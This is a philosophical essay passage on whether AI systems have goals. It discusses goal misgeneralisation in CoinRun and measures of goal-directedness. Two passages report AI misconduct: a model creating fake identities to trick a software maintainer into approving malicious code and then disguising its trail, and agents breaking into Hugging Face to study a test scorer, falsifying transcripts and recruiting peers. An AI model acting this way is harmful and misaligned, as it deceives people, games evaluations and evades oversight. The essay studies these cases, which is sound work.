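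An end can be a creature's own even if someone else gave it to the creature. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd, and parents teach children to love music, but the dog and the child have those ends themselves. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) considers the reply that reinforcement learning lets an AI system develop goals that no one gave it, but answers that even these goals are "ultimately imposed" because they come from the system's architecture and training history. But a bacterium's ends also come from its structure and history. Any difference must rest on the paper's further point that an embryo builds itself, while training only changes the settings of a machine that already exists.

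### What a machine has to lose

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) explain in *A Matter of Time* why building and maintaining oneself might matter. A flame, a thermostat and a cell can all return to a stable state after a disturbance, but a user decides what temperature the thermostat should keep. A cell maintains itself, so its processes can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the cell.

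*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to machine learning. Reinforcement learning gives a system feedback on its performance, but the reward function, the rule that determines what earns a reward, comes from outside the system. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) considers the reply that a data centre, like an animal, has to take in energy and get rid of heat. It answers that the AI system would stop if the electricity failed, because it doesn't produce its own components or work to maintain its supplies. It concludes that such systems have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values".

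López-Díaz and Gershenson are more cautious than this about machines in general. They treat a purpose that comes from within as one sign among several, and deny that it alone separates every organism from every possible machine. On their view, a machine that made and replaced its own parts might have purposes as a cell does. DQN and today's language models fall short because what they do does almost nothing to keep them in existence, not because of their chemistry as such.

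*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) drops the requirement of self-maintenance and instead requires that a system be able to revise its own purpose. It uses the term "proxy teleology" for systems whose tasks and standards of success come from people. But a bacterium can't revise its purpose, and nobody can decide to stop needing water. A woman who drinks because she is thirsty still has a purpose of her own. The ability to revise one's ends seems to be a mark of unusual independence rather than a condition for having any ends.

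### Whether metabolism matters on the other views

Metabolism, the process by which a living body turns food into energy and new parts, matters directly in only some versions of the organism-first view, such as Okrent's and the organisational account. The selected-effect account is also an organism-first view, but Millikan's definition of function covers tools and customs. If learning can take the place of natural selection, a program can meet that definition without being alive.

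Ducasse allowed that belief and desire might be mechanisms, and his definition would not exclude a computer that had both. Searle requires consciousness, so metabolism would matter to him only if consciousness required it, which would need a separate argument. Wright and Dennett have no reason to mention metabolism. Bedau might, because if things can be good only for a living creature, no machine could have purposes in his sense.

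Brandom's view may give something like metabolism a role after all. According to a summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, *AI Assertion* (2025), which Butlin co-wrote, argues that nothing can make assertions unless those it deals with can sanction it. Okrent would add that nobody can punish a thing that neither wants nor needs anything. But a machine might meet this condition without being alive. If training has made a language model reliably avoid some outcome, perhaps that outcome could serve as a punishment.

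Suppose that engineers put DQN in a robot that plays games for money and spends it on electricity and on spare parts to repair itself. On the organisational account, its play now has a purpose it lacked before, because the play helps to maintain the robot. But DQN makes the same moves as before, and it learned them in the same way. If it misses a ball, it misses in the same sense as before, though missing can now be bad for it. Self-maintenance seems to be a better explanation of why failure might harm a system than of how the system can aim at something and fail.

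### Explanations we cannot do without

The case for goals in AI systems can also start from how we explain what they do. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks that Dennett's test makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than as what makes something an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive but isn't what makes them able to.

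List compares goals with gravity. Physicists believe in gravity because their best explanations of how things move refer to it. If we can't adequately explain what an AI system does without referring to its beliefs and goals, he argues, we have similar evidence that it really has them. A description of the system's circuits doesn't count against this, any more than a description of a woman's neurons shows that she didn't want tea. It also doesn't matter that a language model does nothing until someone gives it a task, since a hibernating animal is still an agent. (List's main subject is free will, which he thinks also requires alternatives to choose from and control over one's actions. He doesn't claim that any existing system has it.)

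He excludes thermostats and chess computers because we can explain them without mentioning goals. For example, we can describe a chess computer as following a rule that assigns a next position to every position on the board. But we can also describe a language model as following a rule that assigns probabilities for the next word to every text. If the rule makes goals unnecessary for explaining the chess computer, it is hard to see why it doesn't for the language model.

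List answers that explaining a very complex system without goals may not be feasible in practice. That depends on who is explaining it. Dennett's Martians, who can calculate everything from physics, wouldn't need to mention goals to explain a language model or us. Attributing goals to a system is useful to us partly because of our own limits, but whether the system has goals doesn't depend on whether people, or the computers they build, can follow its workings.

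When the intentional stance works, something about the system must make it work, not only something about us. The weather is also too complicated to follow in detail, but asking what a storm wants doesn't help us predict it. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts an incident that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute reported from a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model looked up the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to trick one of the maintainers into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. These steps have little in common except that they helped to get the code approved or to hide the attempt. Somebody who knew this could have made a good guess at the next step, and this would be true even if nobody were there to guess.

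But a real pattern can fit more than one description. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of Dennett's idea, holds that there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent. If several sets of beliefs and goals predict the system's behavior equally well, the success of one set is weak evidence that the system has those goals, and identifying a particular goal requires further evidence.

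The stance might also succeed for another reason. A program that copied DQN's moves would be just as easy to predict as DQN, but Butlin denies that it would have a goal. List could reply that agency is an ability, and that it doesn't matter how a system acquired it. They disagree about what an agent is, and observing more of the copy's behaviour wouldn't settle that.

Evidence about a system's internal workings could help answer part of this question. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, contrasts theories on which a system represents a goal just by behaving in a certain pattern with theories that require real internal representations. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *does chatgpt have a mind?*, argue from research on the workings of language models that these models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, including teleosemantic ones. List cites Wes Gurnee and Max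 Tegmark's finding that parts of language models reliably encode places and dates. This supports the claim that such models have something like beliefs. It is less helpful in showing that they have goals, because a system can represent facts about the world without representing any outcome as a goal.

### From goals to interests

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that if an AI system has goals, reaching them might matter for the system's own sake. In *AI Wellbeing*, they argue that language agents, which are language models with extra software for memory and action, have desires on most leading theories of mind. Many philosophers think that a life goes well to the extent that desires are satisfied, and on that theory these systems could be well or badly off. The argument works only if the systems' goals are desires and satisfying a desire can benefit something that isn't conscious.

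Butlin rejects the premise about desires, according to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*. He uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across, although he sees no point in it and doesn't want to hear anything. The man has a goal in some sense, but it seems to give him no reason to turn on radios. Butlin concludes that a desire must figure in practical reasoning as well as steer behaviour, and that the agent must acquire and change its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. Some of the best-known language agents are characters in a simulated town, and their designers gave them their goals. Butlin counts these characters as agents but doubts that they have desires.

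Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend the other premise, that satisfied desires can count without consciousness, with a thought experiment. They imagine a creature that behaves and thinks as we do but has no experiences, then give it a single unchanging experience of a plain white field. It is hard to believe that this makes its satisfied desires start to count. Someone who thinks consciousness is necessary can agree, but reply that the creature would have to feel something about getting what it wants. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, says that the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad is arguably enough for a system to matter morally, and may be necessary. If it is necessary, training by reward would not be enough, because a reward in reinforcement learning is only a number and need not feel like anything.

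Some philosophers connect moral status to agency more directly. *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status* (Wilcox 2020) holds that a creature has moral status if and only if it is capable of intentional action. Anyone who combines this with List's argument to conclude that some machines have moral status must reject either Wilcox's claim that whatever has the capacities required for agency can feel, or List's denial of it. *Desire homuncularism* gives a different reason to resist that conclusion. It suggests that the goals of a game-playing program, and perhaps of a language model, are as thin as a thermostat's, however rich the system's picture of the world, and that moral standing requires a kind of caring built up from many simpler parts.

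Questions about responsibility are separate from whether a system has goals. List thinks that an agent can be morally responsible only if it can also think in moral terms, which most animals cannot do. Fourie adds that the law can recognise an agent without treating it as a moral one. A company can sign contracts and be sued in its own name, and courts allowed this without having to find out whether companies have desires. Whether the law should treat an AI system the same way is controversial, but a court could decide this without first deciding whether the system has goals of its own.

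## How to tell which goal an AI system has

If an AI system has a goal, whether or not the goal is its own, we still have to find out which goal it is. A system that does well in training may be aiming at something that only happens to go along with success there, and nobody will notice until the system is in a situation where pursuing that goal no longer leads to success.

### The agent that ran past the coin

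CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on many computer-generated levels. The agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. They tested the agent on levels with the coin somewhere else. It still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

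In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to use them for something other than what earned it rewards. This differs from a failure of skill, such as getting stuck or running into an enemy.

To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a run τ, the sequence of situations and moves from start to finish. One explanation treats the system as an agent that is after some reward. The other treats it as a device that responds to each situation in a fixed way and is after nothing. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system scores badly in the new setting and yet, on average over its runs,

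p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

One test of this method used a small grid where a program had learned to reach a particular square. When the goal was moved and the program went directly to the old square, the calculated probability that it was an agent was 0.9999. For a program that had memorised one route and moved at random anywhere else, the probability was about 0.07. The same calculation gives a probability for each goal on a list that somebody has to supply. In the grid, the list was every square, but for most real tasks nobody knows how to write such a list.

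### Where each view would look

If a machine's purpose comes from its makers, we can identify it by finding out what they wanted. On this view, the CoinRun agent is for getting coins, because that is what it was rewarded for, and it fails when it runs past one. Okrent and the defenders of the organisational account could agree, since they allow machines only the purposes that people give them. Their evidence would be the makers' plans and the code that awards the points. But the code doesn't capture everything the makers wanted. Langosco and colleagues designed their experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, so an agent that went for the moved coin would have spoiled the demonstration. Their "intended objective" is the one they wrote into the reward, not the one they hoped to see the agent pursue.

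A philosopher who thinks purposes come from a history of useful effects would look at the training instead. Every successful run reached both the coin and the end of the level, so the successes don't show which one the agent learned to go for. She could reply that the program awarded points for the coin and not for reaching the end. But heading right earned points *by* leading to the coin, so we can describe what the agent learned as a way of getting coins or as heading right. This is the same problem as the frog and the fly, and more training of the same kind would not solve it.

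Training that distinguishes two possible goals can make an agent more likely to pursue the rewarded one. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the resulting agents went for the moved coin much more often. But such training doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the rewarded goal. In another of their games, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. They placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, and the mouse kept using the corner as its guide until the region was quite large. The mouse's behaviour was therefore evidence for a different goal from the one its training history suggested.

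Dennett would ask which goal best predicts what the agent does when the candidate goals would lead to different actions. In CoinRun, "get to the end of the level" predicts the agent's runs much better than "get the coin", and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reports that this is the goal the agent learned. A further experiment by Langosco and colleagues makes this doubtful. They changed the wall at the end of the level so that the agent could pass through it. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back, but in all 114 cases where this agent reached the wall, it kept going right. They conclude that it had learned to move right, not to get to the wall. The coin also had some effect, since the agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

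A low score alone is poor evidence of a different goal, because the agent may just be bad at the new levels. To check for this, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests whether the agent still does well on levels where the intended goal and the suspected substitute call for the same behavior, and whether it scores well on the substitute goal. For example, in a game where a mouse needs keys to open chests, the mouse can reach at most three chests in the relevant levels. If it carries more than three keys, it probably overvalues keys.

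If having a goal requires representing an end, we have to look inside the network to tell which goal an agent has. The CoinRun agent consists of an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how many points are still to come. The training procedure uses these estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. If the critic represents the agent's goal, that goal is to reach the end wall. But the actor ran straight through the wall, away from the place the critic rated highest.

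So examining the inside of the network doesn't identify a single goal either. The critic assigns value to a place, but the actor chooses the moves, and a system can move to the right without representing a destination. Ducasse's definition requires a desire that causes the act, and this agent may have no represented end, like the rats that kept pressing a lever for spoiled food.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) later examined whether such an agent registers the coin at all. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, they let a CoinRun agent call on a more expert program whenever it was unsure of its next move. The agent rarely called for help when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, and called most often at the far right wall. They suggest that it may have realised there that it would not find a coin. A later experiment in the same paper counts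 against this. They trained a second program to decide when to call for help, using either the picture on the screen or the first agent's internal activity. With the picture, the second program called for help 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the internal activity, the figures were 6.1 and 13.4 per cent, and it seemed to call for help near ledges, wherever the coin was.

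Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. If so, the agent can't have noticed that the coin was missing, and it was probably unsure at the wall only because levels had always ended there. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since the internal state might have contained information about the coin that was too hard for the second program to use.

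A system is easier to inspect when people can read its rules. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that chooses moves with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a move. In training, its goal square was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree alone showed that the agent had not learned to find the goal square in general, and the agent did get stuck when the experimenters moved the square or the lava. But getting stuck is a failure of skill by the standard used for CoinRun, and although the tree shows that the agent lacked the intended goal, it doesn't show that the agent had a different one.

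### Putting a number on it

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, try to measure how well a goal accounts for a system's behaviour. They begin with Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict it. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row with cheese at one end or the other, and it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has four steps:

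1. Choose a goal to test, such as getting the cheese.
2. For every level of success the mouse could have, find the behaviour that is as random as possible while achieving that success. This allows for clumsy mice as well as perfect ones.
3. Among these, find the behaviour that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is moving towards the cheese with probability 0.8.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's actual moves, and subtract the result for pure guessing.

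For this mouse, the answer is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options. (So does one that always runs away from it, because cheese is just as useful for predicting that mouse.)

MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on an agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff while a wind sometimes blows it off course. The more random moves they mixed into its behaviour, the lower it scored. They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. Agents that played perfectly then scored lower for the goal they had been given, since succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But when the researchers searched for the goal that best fitted the agents' behaviour, the score stayed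 high, because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares. The measure can therefore pick out a narrower goal than the one the designers set.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure can't identify the CoinRun agent's goal from the training levels. Every run that reaches the coin on those levels also reaches the end, so reaching the coin and reaching the end must get the same score as goals. The scores would differ only on levels where the coin has been moved. The researchers accept this and suggest that true goals might be the ones that keep predicting behaviour in new settings, but they leave the idea for later work.

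The measure also does not reliably separate means from ends. If a system's choices affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system provably scores at least as high for the earlier outcome. For example, if filling the kettle can improve a woman's afternoon only by getting her tea, she will score at least as high for getting tea as for having a pleasant afternoon, even if she wants the tea only to make the afternoon pleasant.

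How goal-directed a language model appears depends heavily on which outcomes we measure. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the top score for the goal of acting that way, so MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model against the text it produces would tell us little. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures how far a model uses its abilities towards a goal that somebody has given it. According to Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), researchers first estimate what the model can do in controlled tasks, then work out the best behaviour possible with those abilities. A model loses marks for stopping halfway through a task when it could do every step, but not for being unable to do a step. The paper also mentions earlier findings that writing out its reasoning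 makes a model more goal-directed in some cases and less so in others.

This method separates trying from ability, but only for the goal the researchers set. The CoinRun agent would score badly at getting coins, since it could reach them and doesn't. The result wouldn't show that it was heading right instead.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a measure for deciding how closely people should supervise a system. They use "intentionality" to mean the kind of behaviour from which courts infer intent, not the aboutness of mental states. An evaluator would give a system from 0 to 4 points for each of five features: purpose (it keeps to a stable objective), foresight, volition (it starts things without being told to), temporal commitment (it persists despite interruptions) and coherence (its steps fit together as means to ends). The average score puts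 the system on one of five levels, from level 0 (below 1) to level 4 (3.6 or more).

Their only worked example is an imaginary assistant that drafts contracts, which they put at about 3.0, or level 3. They have not yet validated the test, and they warn that human raters may disagree and that a system might fake signs of intention during evaluation. Even a reliable version would measure how *much* a system behaves as if it had intentions, so two equally capable agents could get the same score even if one sought coins and the other sought the end of each game level.

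### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard think no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, a score measures how well a system fits a model that somebody chose, rather than a property of the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard's main argument is that we can always add a further condition to the description of a goal, and they see no general way to tell whether the system is aiming at the goal with the condition or without it. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and it may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. It may or may not still come if we took the protein out. Similarly, a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin.

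They also object that the usual calculations treat a system as the only agent in its environment. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This is a serious practical difficulty because many AI systems now work alongside people and other AI systems. It is less clear that this difficulty makes goals subjective, since the weather a month from now is also too hard to calculate but doesn't depend on who is trying to predict it.

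They also don't expect to find goals by looking inside a system. Different systems can pursue the same goal through quite different inner workings, and a mouse may find cheese by searching for something yellow, without any inner state about cheese. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance.

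The experiment shows less than claimed. The networks only sorted data points, so on Butlin's account they had functions but no goals to find. Failing to read the task from the weights also doesn't show that the networks were no different. Running each one on both tasks could probably have told them apart.

Rajcic and Søgaard discuss the reply that measures of goal-directedness are useful even if they rest on convenient assumptions. They are willing to accept this, provided that researchers state the assumptions and use the measures only where they fit.

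A stronger reply is that most of their questions about the mouse describe experiments. We can swap the cheese for another piece, or offer cheese that the mouse can't eat until tomorrow, and see whether the mouse comes. In CoinRun, people chose to compare the coin with the end of the level, and then the wall with moving right, but they didn't choose the results, just as a surveyor chooses which two towns to measure between but doesn't make up the distance. The question "Is it going for the coin *rather than* the end of the level?" can therefore have an objective answer, even though "What is its goal?" may have no single complete one.

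This reply doesn't remove every doubt, because no set of tests can exclude every alternative that people might think of. Two candidate goals might also lead to the same behaviour in every setting that anyone could arrange. Sometimes an internal difference might decide between them, and sometimes there may be no fact to discover. If there were no fact, the system's goal would be indefinite, like that of a woman who can't say whether she wanted tea or a rest, but it wouldn't depend on who was observing it.

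Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe AI systems in realistic simulations than look for the systems' goals. The experiment with the moved coin also used a simulation, and the experimenters knew to move the coin because they had two possible goals in mind.

### What seven hundred agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. In August, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' work (Wijk,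 Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

The evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. By the time of the attack, the two suggested motives would no longer have led to the same behavior, much as seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level no longer did. Days earlier, the agents had found a way to produce the answers to their tests. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, so stolen answers would have been of little use. Many were already confident that their own task was impossible to solve honestly.

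As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never put such a check in place. The agents' interest in it therefore makes sense only given a false belief, like the actions of a woman who fills the kettle to make tea when there is none in the cupboard. This makes the case far more favourable to Ducasse than CoinRun is. On his view, anyone who accepts the claim about motive must also accept that the agents wanted to know how the scorer worked, believed the attack would help them find out, and attacked because of this desire and belief.

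The written reasoning is good evidence for the first two claims only if we can trust it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that people perceive minds behind fluent text much as they see faces in clouds. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. There was so much material that AI systems had to do much of the reading. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and were not confident that they would have caught it lying. The third claim, that the desire and belief produced the attack, also requires the written reasoning to have guided the agents' actions and not merely accompanied them.

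To call the claim true, Dennett would require only that the goal of studying the scorer predict what the agents did better and in more detail than the goal of stealing answers. It explains why they went on after they had a way to produce the answers. It also predicts that they would lose interest if they learned nothing useful about the scorer. Their activity did fall off, but many of their runs had ended by then, so this is weak support. It would be more informative to repeat the test in a sealed environment, tell some agents convincingly that nobody will check their methods, and see whether they still look for a way to study the scorer. Bennett would add that the goal must unite behaviour that no single mechanism explains, and the agents' many different schemes for fooling the scorer seem to meet that condition.

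On the selected-effect account, or Butlin's account of learning, the claim about motive is partly a claim about training. It is true only if such agents had learned to investigate how people score them because doing so had led to rewards. Messages from July can't establish this, and the investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training. METR has separately proposed that investigators should ask how the "motives" behind such incidents arise from training and deployment. Most people would take that as a question about where a motive came from, but on these accounts the answer would also help settle which motive it was.

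Okrent and the defenders of the organisational account would deny that the agents had any motive of their own. They can't simply attribute the motive to OpenAI, since nobody there wanted an attack. They could argue, as Fourie does about self-preservation, that people gave the agents the goal of passing a test and that studying the scorer seemed necessary to achieve it. "Motivated" would then be shorthand for this explanation. Searle would call the word the investigators' own description, unless the agents were conscious.

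Brandom's view fits the agents surprisingly well, because they asked one another for reasons and held one another to commitments. One agent asked another to "please honor commit". Such a demand could bind an agent only if the agent could end up worse off for ignoring it.

It is also unclear whose motive the claim describes. Wijk and colleagues say that individual agents joined the attack because they thought the research would be widely useful and because they tended to help their "peers". Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tests. This may have been less of a sacrifice than it seems, because agents that recruited others for these experiments often looked for ones with little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. The attack as a whole could still have been about the scorer even if some of the agents that joined it were mainly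 helping others, just as a strike can be about pay even if some of the strikers walked out from loyalty. To find out what one of those agents wanted, an experimenter would have to separate the two aims, for example by giving it a chance to help the others in a way that revealed nothing about the scorer.
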